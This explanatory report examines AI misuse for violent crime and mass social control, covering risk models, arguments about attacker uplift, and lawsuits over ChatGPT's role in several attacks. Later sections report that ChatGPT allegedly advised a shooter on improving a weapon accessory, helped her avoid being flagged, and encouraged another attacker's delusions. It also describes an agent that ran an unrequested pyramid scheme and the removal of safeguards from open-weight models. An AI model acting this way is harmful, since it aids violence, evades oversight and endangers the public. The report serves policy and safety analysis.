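# AI misuse for violent crime and mass social control, and why it is hard to forecast

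## What counts as misuse, and what must happen before it does harm

AI misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with an AI system. The most relevant systems are general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have learned from very large amounts of text, images and code. They answer questions, write software and, as agents, carry out multi-step tasks using tools, other programs or machines. Misuse includes fraud and fake intimate imagery, but this report covers two more serious forms. One is violent crime, in which an attacker uses AI to prepare or commit serious harm to people. The other is mass social control, in which a government uses AI to steer a population's behaviour through surveillance, sorting, censorship and punishment at scale.

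Nobody can say with confidence how likely people are to use AI for violent crime or mass social control. A forecaster would need to know what the next systems will be able to do, how a particular system will behave, and what the people who get hold of it will choose to do with it.

### Misuse, malfunction and harm without ill will

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is what most other writers call misuse. A malfunction is harm from a system doing something neither its developer nor its user intended. Systemic risks arise as widespread AI changes habits, organisations and labour markets, even if nobody intends harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati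 and Kolt, 2026) describes a case that seems to fit this last category, in which pricing software at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at customers' expense.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies misuse by intent, so a system can be misused even when it works perfectly. Better engineering therefore does not necessarily help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully follows its user will also follow one who wants to commit murder. However, they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

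*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), draws the boundary a little differently, sorting risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In misalignment, the AI system does, and it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, nobody means harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. The paper adds that real cases mix these types.

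Their definition of misuse also requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. That works for a criminal with a chatbot account but works badly for a government that builds its own surveillance system. There the developer and the user want the same thing, so on a strict reading no misuse has occurred. The broader definition, harm on purpose by whoever is in charge, avoids this problem. But officials who run such a system will usually say that they are keeping order and harming no one, so "on purpose" has to refer to what they set out to do to people (watch them, silence them, punish them), whether or not they would call it harm.

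Someone can also misuse an AI system by hijacking it, which makes its owner one of the victims. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish people who hijack an agent, for instance to steal the passwords it can access, from people who deploy one for a bad end.

### A lawful request and an unlawful result

The line between misuse and malfunction is hardest to draw when an agent has money and is free to choose its own methods. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent draws up a plan and hires people through an online labour platform to set up a company and organise meetings. Within weeks it is running an illegal pyramid scheme, and the user is shocked to discover this on returning.

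Krook considers each possible culprit and finds that quite possibly none is guilty of the crime. The user gave an instruction but intended no crime, and neither did the developer. The agent carried out the act, but the law does not recognise software as a person capable of intent. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of.

If the user had asked for the pyramid scheme, the case would have been fairly simple legally. Courts have long convicted the person who set a crime in motion rather than a go-between who knew nothing about it. In an old case that Krook cites, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, she passed it to their child, and the child died. The court convicted the husband of murder and did not convict the wife. In the money-making case, the user did not ask for the scheme, so nobody is guilty under this rule.

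Other legal work describes the same gap. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, and that most lawyers do not regard AI agents as agents in that legal sense anyway. The human most closely involved may then be blamed. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal incident in 2018 involving a self-driving Uber test car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver.

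On the definitions above, the pyramid scheme is a malfunction, because neither the user nor the developer intended it. That classification seems right, but it can change quickly. If the user notices the scheme and lets it run for the money, any harm that follows is misuse. A user who deliberately avoids finding out is somewhere in between. Krook would hold such people liable through recklessness or, for risks that are common knowledge, through strict liability, which requires no proof of intent. The victims lose their savings in every case. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers a founder who leaves a whole company to unsupervised agents, and observes that the agents' conduct will either comply with the law or break it, whoever turns out to be liable. A forecast that starts by counting people with bad intentions will miss these cases, and how often agents do things nobody requested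 is a separate problem.

### What a system can do, and what it will do

Capability is what a system can do when someone gets the best performance out of it. Disposition is what it does in practice: which requests it complies with, for whom and on what stated grounds. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes capability as the upper limit of the threat and disposition as what determines how much of it reaches a user. The two need to be measured separately. A model that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, and the same competence makes it worth building. Shah and colleagues report that deleting only the dangerous part of a model's knowledge has so far proved technically hard to achieve.

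Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the misuse of a model's capabilities. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its disposition. Outside the model, they filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and limit who may use the strongest versions. Gardhouse and colleagues judge that such measures work best against a single harmful request and far less well when harm builds up over a long sequence of actions, each of which may look harmless.

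The capabilities are already considerable. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes for AI testing, in which the most capable American systems reached, on average, step 28.5 of a 32-step cyberattack. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, reached step 17. Gardhouse and colleagues concluded in mid-2026 that advanced agents make cyberattacks substantially easier for people with less technical expertise. Bengio and colleagues' evidence on long tasks and persuasion ends in December 2025. By then, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, so half an hour is almost certainly too low for late 2026. In experiments, AI-written text could change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans.

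How far safeguards can limit such misuse depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor them, change the model or cut them off. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and alter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the consequences of releasing the weights: broader access, more freedom to customise, use on one's own machines, no way to withdraw the model, and little way to monitor it. The paper also counts several of these as benefits, since a hospital can keep its patient data in-house and researchers can study the model directly.

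Open-weight models differ from closed ones in an important way for misuse: nobody can recall them after release. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. They say the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Closed models can also be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case by December 2025.

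### Uplift and marginal risk

Even a system that helps an attacker may not help much. Uplift is how much further or faster a person gets with the system than they could have using public sources. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a confident but nonsensical answer gives no uplift.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the idea exact for one type of attack. Attackers differ in how much time *t* they invest. Let p₀(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after that much work with no AI assistant, and p₁(t) the chance with one. Leaving aside the number of attempts and the size of the harm, uplift is the average gap between the two:

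uplift = average of [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] over the times that attackers really invest

An assistant can therefore help some people more than others. It adds little for someone who would have succeeded without it or someone who gives up quickly.

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to society beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it: describe the threat and who poses it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, but stressed that this did not show those studies were wrong.

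AI can provide uplift without adding much marginal risk. A scammer may write a far better phishing email with AI, which is uplift, but if mail filters catch it as reliably as they catch human-written ones, the added risk to the public is small. Much also depends on what the model is compared with. An open-weight model may add a good deal to what people can get from a search engine but almost nothing to what they can already get from a closed model with weak safeguards.

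A serious objection to relying on marginal risk alone is that small increases can add up over successive releases, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Comparing each new model only with the one before it can make every step look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially.

### The chain from intent to harm

Estimates of misuse, however elaborate, come down to a chain of conditions that must all hold:

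expected harm = number of people with intent × chance they use AI × chance the system helps × chance the attempt succeeds × harm if it does

The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Because these probabilities are multiplied, if any one of them is near zero, the overall probability is too. This is why refusals by the model, or a difficult physical step that no software can perform, may matter so much.

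Part of that harm would have happened without AI. If the same people would have tried anyway and done equal damage on success, the marginal risk is:

added harm = number of people with intent × chance they use AI × chance the system helps × (chance of success with help − chance without) × harm

The term in brackets is the uplift. The assumption may understate AI's effect, because AI might also tempt people who would never have tried, or make a successful attack worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) allows for this by first estimating the risk without AI and then estimating how AI changes each factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. It found that no single factor dominated, and it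 advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

For a lone attacker, the first factor is a tiny, mostly unobserved fraction of a very large population. The second depends on the attacker's habits and trust in the tool. Safeguards act on the third. The fourth depends on the attacker's skill, materials and nerve, and on the police. The last is the number of people killed or injured, which is usually small but occasionally enormous.

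Nearly every factor is different when the misuser is a government rather than a lone attacker. There are only about two hundred states, and some announce their intentions in law. Whether officials use AI depends on budgets and procurement. A developer's safeguards may do very little to stop a state, because it can train its own model, give orders to a domestic company or run an open-weight model on its own computers. A state also has the staff and legal powers to act on a model's advice, which a lone attacker lacks.

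| | Violence by a lone attacker or small group | Social control by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One person or a few, often unknown beforehand | Ministries, police and their contractors |
| Does the law forbid it? | Yes, practically everywhere | Often not, since the government writes the law; constitutions and treaties may |
| Resources | Savings, a computer, spare time | Public money, engineers, compulsory access to data, force |
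| How visible is the harm? | Preparation is hidden, the attack is public | Spread over years; people who keep quiet out of caution leave no trace |
| Who could stop it? | The AI developer, police, suppliers, family | Courts, legislators, voters, foreign suppliers, where they have any power |

The chain fits the attacker better than the government. An attack succeeds or fails, whereas the effect of a surveillance programme varies by degree, depending on how many people it reaches, how long it lasts, and how much it changes what they dare to do. An analyst can replace the last two factors with the programme's reach and duration, but the result is then measured in years of lost liberty, and there is no agreed way to weigh those against deaths.

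## The argument that AI makes serious violence easier

People who fear that AI will lead to more violent crime usually rely on some version of an argument with four premises:

1. Some people want to do more harm than they are able to.
2. AI supplies part of what they lack.
3. Safeguards do not reliably stop it from helping them.
4. Defences do not improve as fast as attackers do.

If all four are true, some attacks will succeed or do more damage because of AI. The argument does not establish how many, because "some people" might be a handful worldwide and "part of what they lack" might be the easy part.

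### People who want to do more harm than they can

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive. Klempner, of the AI safety company Alice, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult was well resourced and highly motivated but still failed frequently. Similarly, according to Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, al-Qaida spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious ability to use such weapons.

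Most violence, however, needs very little skill. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Byman and Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Ordinary assaults and murders need even less preparation. Anyone with a knife or a car can already kill, but nearly everyone who has one never wants to. Most terrorist groups also don't want unlimited casualties, because some of their own supporters would be among the dead.

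This objection narrows the premise but does not refute it. Byman and Subrahmanian worry about cults and about people whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society as a whole and have no supporters to lose. They also observe that many simple attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, so even an attacker with a gun may do less harm than intended.

Klempner adds a rule about perseverance: each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. The article reports no data behind the rule, but its consequences are easy to work out. If n₀ people would persist with a plot that takes effort E₀, the number who persist at effort E is:

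n = n₀ × E₀ / E

If AI halves the effort needed to carry out an attack, twice as many people will succeed in doing so. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on how much of the effort AI removes. If finding information is a tenth of the work and AI does all of it, the number of people who succeed rises by only about 11 percent. If most of the work is getting materials, practising and keeping one's nerve, even perfect advice from AI changes that number little.

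### How AI could supply what they lack

The best-known general account of what AI does for attackers predates modern chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected three changes unless defences kept up. First, AI would expand existing threats by lowering the cost of work that used to need skilled people, so more attackers could strike more often and at targets not previously worth the effort. Second, it would introduce new threats. Some would involve tasks no human could do unaided, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and others would exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own AI systems. Third, typical attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

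The four premises require only that AI expand existing threats by letting attackers commit the same crimes with less labour. Brundage and colleagues explain the change in the character of threats through a trade-off that attackers normally face between scale and care. A fraudster can send one crude message to a million people or a well-researched one to ten. Automated research weakens this trade-off, and they thought the same could happen with physical attacks on chosen victims.

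Early criminologists wrote little about AI and violence. For *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) searched five academic databases in October 2017 for work on each area of crime in a standard English handbook of criminal law. Among offences against the person, which range from murder to human trafficking, they found discussion only of harassment and torture. Searches on firearms and on conspiracy returned nothing significant. These results are weak evidence that the risk is low, because the review kept only offences in which AI was an essential factor. A murderer who gets useful advice from a chatbot could have got it elsewhere, so the review would exclude that case, which is the kind the four premises describe.

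AI could help a violent person in five ways: with knowledge, with planning, with encouragement, with recruiting and coordinating others, and through machines that act in the physical world.

The usual objection about knowledge is that the information is already public, and Klempner agrees that it is. He writes that bomb-making manuals and virology papers have always circulated, and that nearly half of lone attackers already consult them. He thinks the attackers who failed anyway lacked someone to tell them what they were doing wrong. Unlike a manual, an AI system may be able to diagnose a failed attempt.

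Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, gives a related reply in *Guardrails Under Test*. He expects an AI's help to build up over a long exchange, as it corrects mistakes and settles doubts. In his view, people who raise the objection imagine instead a single paragraph that enables someone to build a weapon they otherwise couldn't.

AI can advise an attacker but cannot do the physical work. Byman and Subrahmanian write that a would-be maker of biological weapons still needs materials, a laboratory, a competent organisation, and tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a thing and cannot fully write down. AI may be weakening this last barrier. Byman and Subrahmanian cite recent assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues add that several companies released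 models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. These results are far from showing that a novice would succeed. A chatbot also cannot supply materials, and Brundage and colleagues judged that developed countries restrict access to potentially explosive ones reasonably well.

Even sceptics see clear benefits for attackers in planning. An AI system can translate documents, sort through public information about a place or person, and draft an itinerary. Glazzard and colleagues consider this a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability, since terrorists have long been able to study targets from a laptop. They also call the matter curiously under-researched. They cite a review of the literature on AI and terrorism in which only one of 28 studies mentioned what attackers gain from easier access to information, and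 only in passing. Planning with AI also carries risks for the attacker, because the system may invent facts and the record of a conversation may alert police or later serve as evidence.

Encouragement is harder to assess. Byman and Subrahmanian suggest that it may be AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism, because people increasingly use chatbots as companions, and a companion can validate a grievance and keep someone engaged for months. Klempner cites a study that classed 52.9 percent of lone actors in terrorist plots between 1990 and 2012 as socially isolated. Most isolated people never become violent, however. Glazzard and colleagues are unconvinced that technology is often the cause, arguing that people become terrorists through a messy social process. They add that researchers have largely discarded the old "magic bullet" theory that people passively absorb persuasive messages.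 But that research mainly concerns messages sent to an audience, whereas a chatbot answers one person, who sought it out and may already be partly persuaded. Whether this makes an important difference is unknown.

Recruiters have taken up AI more visibly. James Stevenson, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes synthetic news presenters that Islamic State's media producers use for propaganda in various languages. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, had already identified propaganda as the most obvious use. It is less clear that the material wins recruits. Supporters may find AI-generated preaching inauthentic, especially in jihadist movements that prize canonical religious authority. Everyone else is also producing more content, which makes it harder to get attention.

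In a small plot, AI may matter more for coordination than for propaganda. Every accomplice may refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police, and an attacker who can use software for the accomplice's share of the work avoids these risks. Hadley goes further, arguing that a few committed people can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service. Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that AI can replace an organisation, because advanced operations depend on trust, money and experience in the field. Their objection is stronger for large operations than for a plot in which AI replaces an accomplice who would only have done research.

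### Drones and robots

Drones are already used in violence, mostly without AI. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that Islamic State and Hamas had carried out attacks with drones that were not automated. They expected autonomy to let one person direct many machines, and to make precise long-distance attacks possible for attackers other than the countries that could afford weapons such as cruise missiles. They thought it might also make people more willing to attack, since someone who kills through a machine need not be present or look at the victim. King and colleagues report a similar concern about torture, because a machine interrogator feels no pity and the official who deploys it can stay out of the room.

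The advantage of unmanned vehicles to criminals is clearer in nonviolent crime, such as drug smuggling. When King and colleagues wrote, American law enforcement had already seized remote-controlled submarines carrying cocaine. Seizing one may not lead police to anyone, because there is no crew to arrest. By contrast, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, successfully brought over 500 cases between 2000 and 2016 against smugglers who used manned submarines.

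The most prominent recent police assessment is a report on unmanned systems that the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published on 8 December 2025. In *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, Riehle (2026) notes that the war in Ukraine has sped up the development of these systems. Europol's announcement, reposted by Counter-IED Report (2025), described their use in crime as "already here". Europol cited drone pilots selling their services online and a reported increase in drone use around European infrastructure, especially airports. The Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* lists these findings and adds a count by Euronews, in which drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. The count covers disruptions rather than attacks, and does not show who flew the drones or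 why.

Europol's more alarming scenarios, set in 2035, include a move from single drones to swarms and heavier drone use by organised crime, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*. Hart (2025), in *The Verge*, notes that Europol presents the document as foresight, not a firm prediction.

Some criminals hire drone pilots, which suggests that flying well is still a skill they have to buy. More autonomous drones would remove the need to pay for it. So far, the documented cases mostly show that criminals use drones, not that AI has made those criminals more dangerous.

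### Whether attackers would take up the help

An attacker may ignore a useful tool. Glazzard and colleagues develop this objection with the theory of affordances, which began with the psychologist James J. Gibson. An affordance is what a thing lets a particular user do, whatever its maker had in mind. A tree can be food, shelter or a lookout post, depending on the animal. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap timer made to remind motorists about parking could be used in bombs. Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists usually innovate in this way, by finding a new use for something ordinary, and rarely work at the frontier of knowledge.

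They judge what attracts terrorists to a tool by taking two existing checklists, with 19 criteria between them, and reducing these to capability, availability and effect. They admit that nobody has validated either checklist against evidence. Generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) does very well on availability because it is cheap, easy to use and widespread, though only 13 percent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, were online in 2025. It adds to capability mostly by saving time, and they find little effect so far. They also recall earlier alarms, such as President Obama's 2009 warning of terrorist cyberattacks. There has still been no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles, and made their real advances in publicity, through livestreaming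 and social media.

Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, they should like an open-weight model with its refusals removed, since no company can monitor its users or cut them off. He also distinguishes established organisations, which may well be slow to change, from individuals who radicalise themselves online and have no procedures to change. He adds that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

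His reply is strong on availability but weaker on his other points. He calls such a model reliable and mature, yet he also reports that removing refusals can measurably degrade performance, and that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the size class of the best open-weight systems, is too large for an individual to run at home. The version a lone attacker can easily use is therefore probably not the most capable one. That gap may close, and someone could offer a large stripped model as a paid service, as Hadley fears. Still, his reply shows only that terrorists could come to like the technology.

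Slow adoption is an argument about when attackers might use AI, not whether they will. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative, because they can lose people and safe havens when an experiment fails, but also as capable of adopting technology that has become common. Islamic State, for example, used social media and consumer drones that others had developed. The more AI is built into everyday software, the less an attacker has to adopt new tools to use it.

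### Whether safeguards stop it

Imperfect safeguards can still save lives. Klempner's rule is that anything that adds effort makes some people give up, so a refusal could work even if a determined person could get round it. Believing that somebody may be watching can also deter people. Klempner uses the same reasoning to defend safeguards on closed models even though open-weight models exist, because switching to one takes time and skill, and open models are furthest behind on the hardest technical tasks.

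A refusal cannot make an attack much harder than it would have been without AI, because the attacker can still use search engines and books. Klempner also claims that moving to an open model and removing its safeguards would by itself double the effort of an attack. That estimate seems too high for any plot in which obtaining materials is the hard part, and Hadley reports that altered models already circulate as freely as the originals. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on the hosting site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, though this count does not show how capable the models are. They think that many independent developers have little incentive to build in safeguards.

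A developer keeps more options with a closed model, including withdrawing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 with very strict safeguards, and within two days a researcher had obtained answers from it about explosives and dangerous chemistry. The US government then demanded, on export-control grounds, that Anthropic stop providing the model to foreign nationals, and the company took it offline within days of the launch.

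Another problem, which better engineering may never solve, is that a chemist, a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. Refusing all three makes the system useless to people who need it, so Klempner proposes giving advanced abilities only to users who have verified their identity. That could work for the most capable closed systems, though users would lose some privacy. On the whole, the premise looks right as worded, because safeguards stop some people, particularly impatient ones, but cannot reliably stop someone who can use an unguarded model.

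### Whether defences keep up

The premise about defences is the hardest to judge, because police and intelligence services use AI too. Byman and Subrahmanian describe systems that flag suspicious purchases, connect scattered records, and transcribe and translate phone calls. Attackers and defenders have long adapted to each other. When the Provisional IRA used homemade bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them from a distance. Platforms share digital fingerprints of extremist videos so that when one site removes a video, others can detect copies more easily.

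Brundage and colleagues gave a reason to expect defenders against robots and drones to fall behind, at least for a time. The means of attack are cheap and widely distributed, while defences such as detection equipment protect one place each and are too expensive for somewhere like a street market, though an airport can afford them. Police also have a harder job than soldiers. Europol's report, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, says that police may need to stop a drone without destroying it, because its data may identify who controlled it. Europol also complained of technical limitations and regulatory gaps in the police's own use of robots, heise online reports in *Drones and robots in crime fighting*.

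AI is less useful against people who have not yet acted. Terrorism is so rare that a system trained to predict it will mostly flag innocent people, and acting on every alert would require watching a large part of the population. So the premise is plausible for drones over crowded public places, but doubtful for plots that require traceable purchases or messages among several people, where better analysis favours the police. A general verdict would require comparing how quickly attackers' and defenders' capabilities are improving, and no source does this.

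### Which kinds of violence the argument fits

The argument applies best to an attacker who wants to kill many people, is patient, cares little about who dies, and lacks expertise or accomplices more than materials. A person trying to build a bomb alone comes close to this description. The materials may be obtainable despite controls, the methods are old, and inexperience is a common reason for failure, so sustained advice from an AI system could make a real difference.

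The argument applies less neatly to biological weapons. Attackers lack considerable knowledge, but they also face considerable practical barriers, and the case for worry rests largely on how terrible a successful attack would be. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke similarly find that AI raises the severity of worst-case scenarios but only moderately raises that of likelier ones, although small efficiencies can compound over time. The argument could apply strongly to targeted killings by autonomous drones if the drones become cheap and easy enough to use. Established armed groups gain less from technical advice because they often already have experienced members.

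The argument hardly applies to the violence that police deal with every day. Someone who hits a partner, stabs a stranger in a quarrel or drives a car into a crowd doesn't need AI to supply knowledge, an accomplice or a machine. If AI makes such attacks more common, it will do so mainly by encouraging people to commit them, and encouragement is the kind of help whose effect is hardest to demonstrate.

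## What documented attacks show about AI's part in them

Before four attacks between January 2025 and February 2026, the attacker or alleged attacker discussed weapons or violence with ChatGPT. The attacks were a vehicle explosion, two shootings and a school stabbing, and most needed little expertise. If ChatGPT made a difference, it may have done so more through encouragement or convenience than through knowledge. Much of the public information about the conversations comes from claims by victims' lawyers in lawsuits, which no court has yet tested.

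### Las Vegas and Pirkkala

In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on avoiding surveillance, according to an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged the exchanges and said the chatbot's responses contained information already public online and warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

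Four months later, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on the court documents, writes that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. Finnish authorities said he had made hundreds of queries, some of them about mass killings and hiding evidence. The German broadcaster DW reports that he also used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case. He had plenty of time to find the same facts elsewhere, so getting them from ChatGPT may have made little difference. The published facts do not show whether months of conversation strengthened his resolve.

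### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University (FSU), in Tallahassee, killed Robert Morales, the university's dining director, and Tiru Chabba, who was visiting for a catering company. Five or six other people were wounded, according to news reports. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty.

A local television station, WCTV, obtained his conversations from the state's attorney's office, so the record is unusually detailed. He expressed suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when a campus building was busiest. WCTV compared the logs with the police timeline and found that ChatGPT had answered a practical question about a weapon roughly three minutes before the first shots.

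Chabba's family alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages and that the chatbot "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions (Gold, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual responses available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. The company also says that after the shooting it identified an account linked to Ikner and gave the information to police. When Bond (2026) published *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, it was not publicly known whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the account before the attack.

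Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. Software cannot stand trial, so prosecutors would probably have to show that people at the company had guilty knowledge. In late May he also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first such suit by a state, and said the criminal investigation would continue, according to CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*. On 28 September he asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360 reported in *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

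The victims' suits are in federal court. Chabba's family sued in May, and in August a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, Sutton reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). OpenAI's first defence, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026), is that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

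These are mainly arguments about law, and OpenAI can make them without disputing what the logs contain. If the court accepts them, the suits could end before anyone establishes whether ChatGPT made the shooting more likely or more deadly.

Ikner's trial will begin on 8 June 2027, after several delays. He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors plan to seek the death penalty. His lawyers want the state to hand over the evidence from its investigation of ChatGPT and from the lawsuits, including anything that bears on "guilt or penalty", according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. They may be preparing to argue that the chatbot influenced him, which would give a criminal court a reason to examine that claim, even if only at sentencing.

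### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, eight months before Jesse Van Rootselaar killed anyone, OpenAI's automated review system flagged her ChatGPT account for extensive descriptions of gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and the company banned the account. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

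On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police two days later. It told them about a second ChatGPT account of hers, which it said it had found only after the attack. It is unclear why OpenAI took so long to find it. The ban on her first account failed as a safeguard because she returned with a second one and the police did not know about the ban.

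Who made the decision in June 2025 is in dispute. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuits allege that a safety team recommended a police referral and that company leaders vetoed it. They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In a statement, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026).

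In a letter to the town dated 23 April 2026, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived with catastrophic wounds, rejected the apology as late and hollow.

Gebala's family and other victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that month. Teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed more in early September. British Columbia also sued later that month, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

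The Gebala complaint, which Mother Jones describes in *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, alleges that ChatGPT deepened the attacker's fixation on violence because OpenAI had designed it to discuss the subject at all. It also alleges that OpenAI already knew people had used ChatGPT to plan attacks, since the other three attacks all took place before it banned her. The family's lawyers also say that OpenAI published instructions on its help pages for people with deactivated accounts to return. OpenAI declined to comment on specific allegations but said it has a zero-tolerance policy on the use of its tools to assist violence.

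The lawyers' most novel claim is that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychology without a licence, which gave OpenAI a therapist's duty to warn. They rely on *Tarasoff*, a California ruling from the 1970s under which a therapist may have to act when a patient threatens someone. The comparison is strained because a therapist knows the patient and OpenAI's reviewers had only a stranger's messages, though they had read enough of them to ban her.

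For months almost nothing was public about what ChatGPT had said to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Mother Jones then published two reports based on the conversations. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), ChatGPT praised a gun accessory she had made, advised her on improving it, and at another point helped her avoid being flagged. The magazine's publisher is not neutral, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But others will soon be able to check its account, because on 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed. She allowed narrow redactions, chiefly of guidance on making weapons.

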